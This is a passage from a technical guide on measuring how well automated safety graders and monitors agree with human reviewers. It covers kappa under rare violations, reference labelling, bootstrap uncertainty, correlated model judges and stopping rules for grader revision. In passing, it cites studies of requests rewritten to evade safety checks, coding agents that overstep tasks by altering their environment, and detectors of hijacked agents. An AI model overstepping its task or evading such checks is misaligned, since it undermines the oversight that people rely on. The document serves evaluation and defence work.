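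**The Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation between the two raters' labels, with violations coded as 1 and safe responses as 0. It equals kappa when the human and the grader flag equally often. Here the grader flags more often, and the correlation falls more slowly than kappa as violations become rarer. It still falls from 0.85 to 0.36, so although it is a sound statistic, it doesn't solve the prevalence problem. It is undefined for the always-safe grader because that grader's labels never vary, though software often reports 0.

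**Class-specific agreement** measures agreement on violations and on passes separately. Gwet credits Cicchetti and Feinstein with pointing out that researchers may want to know both. Agreement on violations, which machine-learning researchers know as the F1 score, is twice the number of responses that both raters flag, divided by the total number of flags from both. At 5% prevalence this is 2 × 450 / (500 + 925), or 0.63. The same calculation for passes gives 0.97. Comparing the two is more informative than averaging them.

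When violations are rare, kappa is only slightly lower than agreement on violations. At 5% prevalence, kappa is 0.61 and agreement on violations is 0.63. At 1%, they are 0.25 and 0.26. Adding thousands more easy responses that both raters pass hardly changes either number. So on a set with few violations, kappa mostly measures how well the human and the grader agree about which responses are violations, which is usually what a safety team wants to know.

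The last row of the table, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is the only one that stays constant across the three prevalences and gives the always-safe grader a zero. Because it doesn't depend on prevalence, it can't show that most flags are wrong at 1% prevalence, and neither can any other statistic that is independent of prevalence.

### How recent studies have handled the problem

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) rewrote harmful requests to remove suspicious wording and used a grader to decide whether models' answers were unsafe. They checked the grader against the majority vote of three human experts on 100 responses. The grader matched the majority vote on 90% of the safety labels, while pairs of experts agreed on 82% on average. Golchin and Wetter reported percentage agreement because one class was much more common than the other, which they said can inflate chance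 agreement and make kappa less informative.

Rare violations do raise chance agreement, but that also makes 90% agreement hard to interpret. If the classes were balanced, kappa would be about 0.80. If the experts and the grader each put 90 of the 100 responses in the common class, it would be 0.44. If the experts put 90 there and the grader put all 100 there, it would be 0. The agreement analysis doesn't give the class counts, so readers can't tell which case is closest. Publishing the four cells of the table would have shown them this without kappa.

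*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether coding agents overstep their tasks, for example by changing the software environment unnecessarily. Three annotators labelled 200 runs, and the researchers compared the majority labels with those of three candidate graders. On environment changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 98% agreement with the majority labels but a kappa of −0.01. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose as their main grader, had 92.5% agreement and the same kappa. They attribute the low values largely to the prevalence paradox, which they say mechanically lowers kappa when violations are rare.

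The arithmetic suggests a less reassuring explanation. If both figures come from the same 200 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the annotators disagreed on four of them. Kappa would have been clearly positive if they had both flagged even one of the same runs, so they can't have flagged any in common. By the same reasoning, for Gemini 3 Flash, one side must have flagged one run and the other 14, with no overlap. The benchmark still relies on this grader for its main finding that agents compromised the environment in up to 53% of runs in one setting.

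A few mismatches can produce a very low kappa, as Do and colleagues point out. With so few violations in the sample, neither a kappa near zero nor 98% agreement shows whether the grader is good at finding them. Gemini 3 Flash had 96.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.85 on whether agents had read the right files. This is much better evidence because agreement on passes alone can't produce a kappa that high.

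### When most flags are false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical effect of rare failures at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company ran automated graders over its products' output and sent the flags to analysts. A second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from six months of grading and did not corroborate 94% of them. The team then revised 21 graders. It chose a model for each, softened many of the rubrics and, for most graders, required several runs to agree before raising a flag.

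On a synthetic benchmark of 2,482 cases, the original graders raised 4,002 flags, 24 of them correct (0.6% precision). The revised graders raised 88 flags, 43 of them correct (49% precision). Each grader checked every case, so there were about 52,000 verdicts in total, and specificity rose from roughly 92% to 99.9%. Even with the original 92% specificity, analysts had to read 167 flags to find one real failure.

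Kappa would have exposed the original problem. It can't exceed agreement on violations, which is at most 0.012 when precision is 0.6%, even if the graders missed nothing. After the revision, the maximum possible kappa was 0.66. The actual values are unknown because nobody labelled all the cases that the graders passed.

For the same reason, the improvement in precision doesn't show that the graders catch most failures. The revised graders flagged all 570 cases in a separate set of severe, deliberately unambiguous failures, but the team didn't measure how many moderate or borderline failures they miss. Requiring unanimous runs makes such misses more likely. Rohlfs and colleagues consider this acceptable for a queue that guides product changes, but not for frontline moderation. The two precision figures also come from different audits, one of which used fixed rules for part of the work. In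 addition, the team reported results on the same benchmark it used to tune the graders.

Security tools have the same difficulty. In the study of hijacked agents, the detector mentioned above had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would rank a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time. With a threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one at 2% prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, its calculated precision was 0.4%.

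### Choosing numbers for the question

| Question | Numbers that answer it |
|---|---|
| Did a revision improve the grader on the same labelled set? | Kappa, with sensitivity and specificity |
| Is one grader better than another tested elsewhere? | Sensitivity and specificity, if the two sets contain similar responses |
| How many flags will be wrong in use? | Precision at the prevalence expected in use |
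| Do the human and the grader recognise the same violations? | Agreement on violations, or kappa when violations are rare |
| Do two raters usually give the same label? | Raw agreement or AC1 |

The first row is the one that matters for convergence, and it applies only while the labelled set stays the same. If the developer adds a batch of difficult violations halfway through, kappa can jump even though the grader hasn't changed. The developer then has to rerun earlier versions of the grader on the new set before comparing them with later ones.

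Developers need to report precision and sensitivity together. As *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out, a detector can have high precision but miss most risks, or catch most risks but raise too many false alarms. When the grader outputs a score, the developer can also choose the threshold for flagging. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recommends evaluating safety detectors at the threshold they will use in operation, especially when that threshold gives a very low false-positive rate, because averages over all thresholds can hide poor performance at such rates. For a grader facing 1% prevalence, sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.5% is far more relevant than sensitivity at 5%, where at least 83% of flags would be wrong.

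## Choosing the human labels and measuring uncertainty

The calculations so far use one person's labels as the correct answers and don't account for sampling error. But reviewers disagree and make mistakes, and a different sample of 1,000 responses would give a different kappa. Both problems limit what a developer can conclude when kappa rises by a few hundredths after a rewrite.

### How teams make reference labels

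Usually, at least two people label the same responses using the grader's rubric. They don't see each other's labels or the grader's, because a reviewer who sees another verdict first may go along with it. The team calculates the reviewers' agreement from these first labels. Disagreements then go to adjudication, where the reviewers discuss each one or a third person with authority over the policy decides. This produces one reference label per response.

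Adjudication is slow, but it shows why people disagreed. Some disagreements are slips, while others reveal a question the rubric leaves open, such as whether dangerous instructions still count as a violation if they wouldn't work. If the adjudicator settles that question with a new rule, the team has to add the rule to the rubric. Otherwise they will be testing the grader on a rule it never received.

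With three or more reviewers, teams often skip the discussion and take the majority label. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) objects that this obscures minority views, especially in areas like safety and content moderation where disagreement is common. The minority may also be right. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out that in hate-speech labelling, a single annotator from an underrepresented group is often the one who spots the offensive content.

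A majority vote can hide disagreement between reviewers. In the earlier example, all three reviewers flagged 30 of the 1,000 responses, two flagged another 20, and only one flagged a further 20. The majority labels therefore contain 50 violations, but in 20 of these, one reviewer saw no violation. A grader that catches the 30 unanimous violations and misses the 20 disputed ones has a sensitivity of 60%. A grader that catches the disputed violations and misses 20 of the unanimous ones has the same sensitivity but is far more worrying. A team can tell these graders apart if it keeps each reviewer's labels.

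Whether to collect more labels per response or label more responses depends on the measure. Pandita and Homan ran simulations based on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that many people had rated for safety, to estimate how many labels are needed to detect a difference between two models. Accuracy against the majority label needed 1,000 labels and did best with one per conversation. A measure that compares the full spread of opinion needed only 500, with 80 people rating each conversation. Kappa against a single reference label is more like the accuracy measure, so labeling more responses is usually better. But reviewer agreement can't be measured with one label per response, so several people should still label at least a random subset.

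### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the level of agreement among independent reviewers on the same responses. If reviewers have a kappa of 0.60 with each other, a grader with a kappa of 0.58 against one of them matches that reviewer about as well as another reviewer would. A low ceiling is usually a reason to fix the rubric or train the reviewers before spending more time on the grader.

The term "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a very good grader can agree with the reviewers more than they agree with each other. In Gwet's example at 5% prevalence, two fallible reviewers had an expected kappa of 0.25 with each other, but each would have 0.43 with a grader that made no mistakes.

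A grader may beat the ceiling because it has learned one reviewer's habits rather than because it is more accurate than a human. Suppose a developer refines the rubric against the labels of reviewer A, who treats any mention of a drug dose as a violation, and after several rewrites the grader does the same. Its kappa with A is now 0.75, whereas reviewers B and C reach only 0.60 with A. Comparing the grader with B and C helps to distinguish the two explanations. A grader that is more accurate should beat the ceiling with all three reviewers, but one that has copied A should agree with B and C about as well as A does.

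A comparison with the ceiling can also mislead if the grader and the experts are measured against different references. Golchin and Wetter's grader had 90% agreement with the experts' majority vote, while the experts had 82% pairwise agreement with each other. The first figure is not directly comparable with the second, because a majority vote is less noisy than a single expert's label. If the labels were binary (safe or unsafe), 82% pairwise agreement means that the three experts were unanimous on 73 of the 100 responses and split on 27. The average expert then matched the majority on 91%, slightly more often than the grader did. This comparison slightly favours the experts, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority.

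### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues' test removes that advantage by leaving each reviewer out in turn. At least three reviewers label the same responses, and 50 to 100 responses are usually enough. The steps are:

1. Leave out one reviewer, say C.
2. For each response, calculate the share of the remaining reviewers who match the grader's label, and the share who match C's.
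3. Give the grader a point if its share is at least as high as C's, and give C a point if C's share is at least as high as the grader's. Both score when they tie.
4. Average the points over all responses. This gives the grader's "advantage probability" over C, and C's over the grader.
5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the grader's probability exceeds C's minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the higher cost of human labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
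6. Repeat this for every reviewer, and correct the results for having run several tests.
7. Pass the grader if it beats at least half of the reviewers, which means two out of three.

Suppose A, B and the grader flag a response and C passes it. With C left out, the grader matches both remaining reviewers and C matches neither, so only the grader scores a point. With A left out, the grader and A both match B but not C, so they tie.

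The standard version is unsafe when violations are rare. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a grader which always gives the most common label can pass, because it ties on nearly every response. At 5% prevalence, a reviewer who flags 5% of responses can beat the always-safe grader on at most that 5%, well within an allowance of 0.2. They propose weighting each response by the inverse frequency of its majority label, so that violations count as much in total as safe responses. This makes the test much more demanding. With 5 violations among 100 responses, their formula gives an effective sample size of 19, below the 30 they consider necessary for the t-test.

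*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for projects in which different people label different responses. It draws several human labels for each response (three by default), replaces one with the grader's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after over many random resamples. By default, the grader passes if alpha reliably falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the alpha for the human labels. A grader that labels everything "safe" should fail, because alpha corrects for chance. In the three-reviewer example, replacing one label per response with "safe" would lower alpha from 0.72 to about 0.34, a much larger fall than the 0.03 permitted.

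The human labels on DICES had an alpha of 0.20. Omar and colleagues found that replacing a human label with a model's label lowered alpha for ten of the eleven models they tried. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a grader that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1. They also note that bias shared by the humans and the grader limits every test based on human labels.

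### Comparing people and models on the same incidents

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small study with most of these elements. The tracker uses a language model to classify reports of harm involving AI. This task differs from grading responses, but the same questions apply. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements to reach consensus labels. MIT compared the reviewers' original labels with each other and compared the labels from eight models with the consensus.

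The reviewers' quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. Several models matched or beat the reviewers' kappa on severity, but four of the eight models had a negative kappa on the EU risk level. MIT asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where they had disagreed with the consensus, and to propose clarifications to the prompt. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classification schemes.

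This is weak evidence that the model is as good as a reviewer. MIT measured the improvement on the same ten incidents it used to develop the clarifications, and reclassifying one incident changes an exact-match score by ten percentage points. MIT acknowledges both problems and plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents. As in Golchin and Wetter's study, the comparison also favours the models, because the human baseline compares one person with another, while the models are compared with a consensus from which discussion has presumably removed some errors. Comparing each reviewer's original labels with the consensus would give a tougher baseline, though it would favour the reviewers because they helped to write the consensus.

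### Sampling when violations are rare

A random sample of 1,000 responses at 1% prevalence contains about ten violations, too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Developers therefore often enrich the sample by including more responses that are likely to be violations. The easiest way is to draw half the sample from responses the grader flagged and half from those it passed.

This changes the statistics a great deal. For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the expected results at 1% prevalence are:

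| | All responses | Enriched sample, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of violations | 1% | 7.7% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 95% | 54% |
| Precision | 15% | 15% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Flagged responses are 5.85% of the total but half of the sample, so the sample over-represents the grader's false alarms and under-represents its misses. Only precision is unaffected, because it depends on flagged responses alone.

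The developer can correct the distortion by giving each response a weight equal to its group's share of all responses divided by that group's share of the sample. The weight is 0.0585 / 0.5, or 0.117, for a flagged response and 0.9415 / 0.5, or 1.883, for a passed one. With the weighted counts, the expected kappa returns to 0.25. The weights depend on how the developer drew the sample, so they stay the same when a revised grader labels the same responses, even if it flags different ones.

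Weights can't add information that the sample lacks, however. The grader misses about one violation in every 1,000 responses it passes, so the 500 passed responses in the sample contain half a missed violation on average. More than half of such samples would contain none, and the developer would then estimate a sensitivity of 100%. The estimate would be about 83% with one miss and about 70% with two. Reweighted kappa would hardly change, at 0.26 with no misses, 0.25 with one and 0.24 with two. A developer watching only kappa would not notice that the sample provides almost no information about how many violations the grader misses.

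Sources other than the grader's own flags, such as user reports, a different grader's flags or prompts that have caused trouble before, are better for enriching the sample because they can turn up violations that the grader misses. The developer still has to include some responses from outside these sources and record each response's chance of selection so that the sample can be reweighted.

### Standard errors and the bootstrap

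For a simple random sample of n responses, the approximate standard error of kappa is

SE = sqrt(p_o(1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the 1,000-response table, the square root is 0.0062. Dividing by 0.095 gives 0.065, so kappa is 0.58 plus or minus 0.13. With 200 responses in the same proportions it would be plus or minus 0.29, an interval from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

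Dividing by 1 − p_e widens the interval when violations are rare. With the same 96% raw agreement on a balanced set of 1,000 responses, the interval would be only plus or minus 0.02. At 5% prevalence, this developer would need about 6,500 labelled responses to reach plus or minus 0.05.

The formula treats chance agreement as known exactly, although the developer estimates it from the same sample. The bootstrap avoids this assumption. The developer draws 1,000 responses at random with replacement from the original 1,000, so some appear several times and others not at all, calculates kappa for this resample, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting kappas form the interval, which for this table is about plus or minus 0.12. The method also works for sensitivity, weighted kappa and almost any other statistic.

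Bootstrap resampling has to match how the data were collected. Anthropic's coding-agent test ran each of 122 prompts ten times. The ten transcripts from one prompt are not independent, so the bootstrap should draw whole prompts with all their transcripts. For an enriched sample, it should draw separately within the flagged and passed groups. If a sample contains no missed violations, none of its resamples will either, so the bootstrap will show perfect sensitivity with no uncertainty.

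When two versions of a grader label the same responses, a paired bootstrap gives a more precise comparison. In each resample, the developer calculates kappa for both versions and records the difference. The effects of responses that are easy or difficult for both versions then mostly cancel out.

Consider two of the versions described earlier. One caught 30 of the 50 violations with 20 false alarms, for a kappa of 0.58, and another caught 40 with 30 false alarms, for 0.65. Suppose the second version keeps all the first one's flags and adds 20 more. If each had labelled its own sample, the difference would be 0.07 plus or minus about 0.16. Pairing reduces the margin to about 0.09, which still doesn't rule out zero. The evidence on sensitivity is much stronger, since the second version gained ten violations and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, ten gains in a row would happen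 about once in a thousand times. The developer can be confident that the new version catches more violations, but not that its kappa is higher. (Picking the best of many versions adds a further bias that this interval doesn't include.)

With more data, paired comparisons can detect very small effects. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) used paired bootstrap intervals on about 2,900 agent transcripts to compare graders with and without extended reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning raised the rank correlation with the reference scores by 0.012, and the interval excluded zero.

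### When the same grader changes its answer

A language model can give different verdicts on the same response. The best-known cause is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports an experiment in which a grader scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores still ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, so the noise affected individual verdicts more than the overall ordering.

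Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found this problem in an open-source safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool didn't set a temperature for its grader, so the model provider silently used its default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, the verdicts on some borderline responses switched between pass and fail up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most probable next word every time, helped, but the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline responses still changed. Some newer Claude models no longer offer a temperature setting.

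*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) attributes the remaining variation partly to tiny numerical differences introduced by the software that runs the model. It notes that these differences can change a verdict only when the grader rates the two options nearly equal. A verdict that flips may therefore accurately indicate a borderline case, and the paper recommends averaging over repeated runs.

Even a few borderline responses can affect kappa. If the grader had a 50% chance of flagging each of ten violations among the 50 in the table, kappa would typically differ by about 0.03 between two runs of the same version. A developer could easily mistake that difference for the effect of a rewrite. Running the old version twice shows how large such differences are, and taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces them. Repetition doesn't correct a consistent error, though, and Apollo Research found that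 averaging repeated scores from one model barely improved most graders' calibration.

### Separating bias from noise

Kappa and its interval don't show why a grader and its reviewers disagree. The grader might be consistently stricter, which one sentence in the rubric could fix, or it might disagree in both directions with no obvious pattern. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a statistical framework for telling these apart. It uses a generalised linear model, a form of regression that also handles outcomes such as pass/fail labels and severity scores. For pass/fail labels, a version with all the main terms would be:

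log-odds of a flag = baseline + grader + target model + item + (grader × target model) + (grader × item)

The "grader" term measures how strict each human or automated grader is on average, and the "target model" term measures how often each model under test gets flagged. The "item" term measures how often each question draws flags, whichever model answers. The interaction between grader and target model can reveal a grader that favours answers from its own model family, and the interaction between grader and item can reveal one that is unusually strict or lenient on particular questions. An extended version treats humans and automated graders as two groups and estimates the average difference between them.

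The framework is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each term. Dubois and colleagues also use the fitted model to simulate new scores and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for each simulation, which gives an interval for alpha. They then remove each grader's average strictness and recalculate alpha. In their example, alpha was below zero before this adjustment and rose substantially after it, so most of the disagreement came from a consistent difference in strictness. The data were simulated, so the example illustrates the method but is not evidence about real graders. The approach also needs more data than a single kappa, because estimating the item terms requires several answers to each question.

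### Why more models cannot replace the reviewers

Using the majority vote of several models as the reference is cheaper than collecting human labels, but the vote can be weak evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* uses the example of ten models that vote eight to two. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, and each model were right 80% of the time and made its mistakes independently, the odds in favour of the majority would be about 4,000 to 1. But if the eight were near-copies of one model and the two were near-copies of another, the evidence would amount to one vote against one.

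Real panels are closer to the second case than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, using questions that 100 people had each labelled. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

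effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine models (k = 9) and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that all nine models were wrong on 51 questions (5.1%), when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. On those questions, the panel's unanimity would have looked like excellent evidence for a wrong answer.

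Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* studied more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

Statistical corrections for models that vote together remove some errors but not all. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), the paper behind Amazon's article, describes a method that estimates which models tend to vote together and discounts their agreement. On a toxicity task with ten models, the method was 79.2% accurate, compared with 69.4% for a weighted majority vote. The paper also proves that a method which assumes independence can keep mislabeling a fixed share of items however many models join the panel, even if each model is better than chance. The dependence-aware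 method learns from the models' votes without any human labels, but it took reference labels to find out that it was still wrong on about a fifth of the toxicity items.

Apollo Research knew the risk of using model-made reference labels and used them anyway. Several models, given details of the failure that the researchers had planted, scored and reviewed each transcript in stages. The team adjusted this process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand. Apollo still warns that its results are circular, because a grader scores well by agreeing with other models. Its two strongest graders, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any grader's correlation with the reference.

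## Revising a grader and deciding when to stop

Once a team has human labels and knows how much kappa varies by chance, it can improve the grader by reading the cases where the grader and the labels disagree, then rewriting the instructions. Deciding when to stop is harder, because the team tests each new version on the same responses that prompted the rewrite, and if it tries enough versions, one will eventually get a good score by luck.

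### The revision loop

A careful version of the process has six steps:

1. Two or more reviewers label a trial batch with a draft rubric, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the rubric until they apply it consistently.
2. They label the full sample. The team freezes these reference labels and splits the responses at random into a development set and a held-out set.
3. The grader labels the development set.
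4. The developer reads each disagreement and decides whether it is a grader error, a label error or a gap in the rubric.
5. The developer revises the grader, reruns it on the whole development set, and records kappa, sensitivity and specificity. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the results satisfy a stopping rule.
6. The developer runs the chosen version once on the held-out set.

The first step often takes several attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) typically answers, reviews and refines its test questions and answer guidance over two or three rounds before finalising them. In its guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic calls a task good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on it, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements.

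Safety rubrics are especially hard to settle because a harmless request can still get a harmful response. Anthropic's November 2026 guide, *Building strong safety evaluations*, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. This includes responses to people who mean no harm, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. Two reviewers could agree that this user is harmless and still disagree about whether the answer raises the risk. Anthropic also warns that a flawed evaluation weakens any safety claim based on it.

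Freezing the labels matters because otherwise a rise in kappa could come from changes to the labels instead of changes to the grader. It also helps if reviewers label the responses themselves instead of approving draft labels. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, describes trying Anthropic's software for building graders on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant. At one point the tool showed reviewers total label counts and asked whether they would have scored any case differently, but didn't give them enough information to tell. Reference labels approved this way would contain many of the grader's own mistakes.

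The developer should keep related responses in the same set when splitting the sample. If five transcripts from one prompt land in the development set and five in the held-out set, the held-out check partly tests the grader on responses similar to those used to revise it. Both sets also need plenty of safe responses that look dangerous, because a development set of mostly violations would favour any rewrite that makes the grader flag more.

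### What a disagreement means

A disagreement is a grader error if the rubric is clear and the human applied it correctly. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations gives an example from CORE-Bench, a test of AI agents, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%, then 95% after a researcher fixed this and other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup.

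Many disagreements between a grader and a human reviewer are not grader errors. Roy (2026), in *Beyond Omission*, used a grader to check whether models' answers in English and Bengali contained the information a user needed. One reviewer independently rated 352 items from 60 responses and disagreed with the grader on 17. Roy classed three as grader errors and seven as judgement calls. In the other seven, the reviewer had been more lenient than the written standard. A developer who treated all 17 as grader errors would have rewritten the grader's instructions to match the reviewer, including where the reviewer was too lenient.

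A rubric gap exists when the written criteria allow either answer. Someone with authority over the policy then has to choose one, and reviewers have to relabel every response the new rule affects, including those where the human and the grader had agreed. Earlier versions of the grader also need new scores on the relabelled set.

Disagreements with a language model can also expose faults in criteria that people wrote for each other. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five models apply a checklist of 21 yes/no questions about how well scientific papers reported their methods. On one item, the models matched the human experts only about 10% of the time. Random answers would have matched about half the time, so the models must have been consistently reading the question differently from the experts.

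The researchers then revised the checklist. They replaced vague terms with observable criteria, split questions that asked two things at once, removed "if so" follow-ups, and limited the items to information that a paper could reasonably contain. Both raw and chance-corrected agreement improved, but the human answers came from the old wording and the models' answers from the new. The improvement suggests that the new wording better describes what the experts had been doing, though it doesn't show that two experts using the revised checklist would agree more with each other.

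van der Kuil and colleagues also found that the models often ranked papers in the same order as the humans if the analysis kept only high-agreement items. That shortcut would be dangerous in a safety rubric. Dropping the criteria that cause disagreement raises kappa by changing the policy, and the disputed criteria may be the ones that matter most.

### How to revise the grader

The easiest revision is to add an instruction for each disagreement, such as "do not flag advice about insulin pens", but each instruction may fix only one response in the development set. A general rule, such as "standard safety advice for a prescribed medicine is acceptable", is more likely to work on new responses. It can also cause new errors, so the developer has to rerun the grader on the whole development set, including the responses it already graded correctly.

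More elaborate methods don't necessarily produce better graders. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to build one:

- a single rubric;
- metaprompting, in which a model refines the rubric;
- a list of items for the grader to check;
- criteria decomposition, which breaks the rubric into smaller criteria;
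- DSPy, software that optimises prompts automatically.

The tests covered essays, two kinds of biology task and HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The single rubric did best, reducing the average scoring error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Metaprompting and DSPy often added noise or overfitted the synthetic data used to check them, and criteria decomposition consistently did worse than simpler methods. The tests measured the size of the error on a numerical scale, so the results don't show how much kappa would change on a pass/fail safety label.

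These findings seem to conflict with the common advice to split grading among several graders. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations suggests a separate grader for each dimension of a task. Husain objected that Anthropic's tool had bundled four checks into one grader, three of which ordinary code could have handled. The findings and the advice are compatible if developers split a grader only where it answers separate questions. For example, a developer can use one grader for whether a response reveals private data and another for whether it encourages self-harm, and measure agreement on each. Breaking "does this response encourage self-harm?" into a dozen smaller judgements and recombining them is closer to what Dev and colleagues tested. But their evidence covers only four benchmarks, so a developer with enough labels should try both designs.

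Anthropic also suggests letting a grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. The developer has to decide in advance how to count that answer. If unknowns are left out of the calculation, a grader could get a higher kappa by answering "Unknown" on the difficult responses. If people will review the unknowns, the fair approach is to report both kappa for the remaining responses and the share marked "Unknown".

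### Four stopping rules

Suppose a development set contains 2,000 responses, 200 of them violations, and a developer produces six versions of a grader.

| Version | Violations caught | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 150 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 168 | 48 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 176 | 42 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 178 | 42 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 177 | 40 | 0.83 |

**A fixed threshold** is the simplest rule. The documentation for AgentScope, a toolkit for building AI agents, describes developers refining and re-validating a grader until it meets quality thresholds. With a threshold of 0.70, the developer would stop at version 2, which misses a quarter of the violations. After two more rewrites, the grader would have caught 26 more violations and raised 18 fewer false alarms. Version 2 might also miss the threshold on new responses, since its 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.76.

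The rule also makes a developer more likely to pass by trying more versions of a grader, even if none is an improvement. Suppose a grader's true kappa is 0.60 and its measured kappa has a standard error of 0.065, as in the earlier table of 1,000 responses. One measurement has a 6% chance of reaching 0.70. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 0.70 is 72%.

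**A plateau** is the point where further rewrites stop raising the score. Here the grader reaches it at version 4, after which kappa rises by less than 0.01. But a grader can also level off at a poor score, or appear to level off because the development set is too small to detect improvement. Kappa rises by 0.08 between versions 2 and 3, for example. With only 200 responses in the same proportions, the margin of error on that gain would be at least 0.09, and the developer might wrongly conclude that version 3 was no better than version 2.

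Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) stopped revising the grader for *HelpBench* when the correlation between its scores and human scores stopped improving. The benchmark tests advice on digital privacy, safety and security with 450 questions, each with its own rubric. An expert scored one model response per question, and a second researcher checked the scores. To revise the grader, the team had it explain its verdicts on random subsets of questions and refined the descriptions of criteria such as tone and relevance. The final correlation was 0.85 overall, with 0.96 for factual criteria and 0.78 for tone, relevance and similar criteria.

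The factual result is very good, but the lower figure is harder to interpret. Meiklejohn and colleagues attribute it to the subjectivity of those criteria, which both the grader and the researchers may have applied inconsistently. If so, the plateau may reflect noise in the human scores. The second researcher discussed each expert's scores until they agreed, so no independent human ratings exist to show how high the correlation could have gone.

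Correlation is also a weak choice for this stopping rule because it ignores consistent strictness or leniency. A grader that scored every response ten points too high would still correlate perfectly with the experts. HelpBench reports absolute scores, including an average of 82%, so an error like that would affect its main results.

The **human ceiling**, the agreement between independent reviewers, is a more meaningful target than a round number, but it fails when the reviewers agree poorly. In MIT's study of AI incidents, the reviewers had a kappa of only 0.31 on severity, and several models matched or beat it. A developer using this target could have stopped immediately, even though the low human agreement was a reason to clarify the severity scale. A grader can also reach the ceiling while making much worse errors than a person would, for example by missing every violation in one language.

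Measuring agreement between successive versions of a grader requires no human labels, so a developer can do it on any number of responses. If two versions differ on 0.5% of responses, their raw agreement with the reference labels can differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. But when violations are rare, two versions can agree on nearly every response and still differ greatly in sensitivity. Among 10,000 responses with 100 violations, a rewrite that raised sensitivity from 40% to 90% might change only 50 labels, so the two versions would agree 99.5% of the time.

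The comparison also can't reveal mistakes that both versions share, but it is useful for finding responses to label. If versions 5 and 6 disagree on 80 of 20,000 unlabelled responses, the developer will learn far more about the last rewrite by reading those 80 than by reading 80 chosen at random.

### The best of many versions

A developer who tries many versions usually keeps the one with the highest kappa. That score is biased upwards, because a version can win by being good or by being lucky. Suppose 20 versions all have a true kappa of 0.60, with independent normally distributed errors and a standard error of 0.065. The highest of 20 such errors is 1.87 standard errors above zero on average, so the winner's expected score is

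0.60 + 1.87 × 0.065 = 0.72

None of the rewrites has improved anything. A chart of the best score so far would nevertheless show steady progress:

| Versions tried | Expected best kappa | True kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
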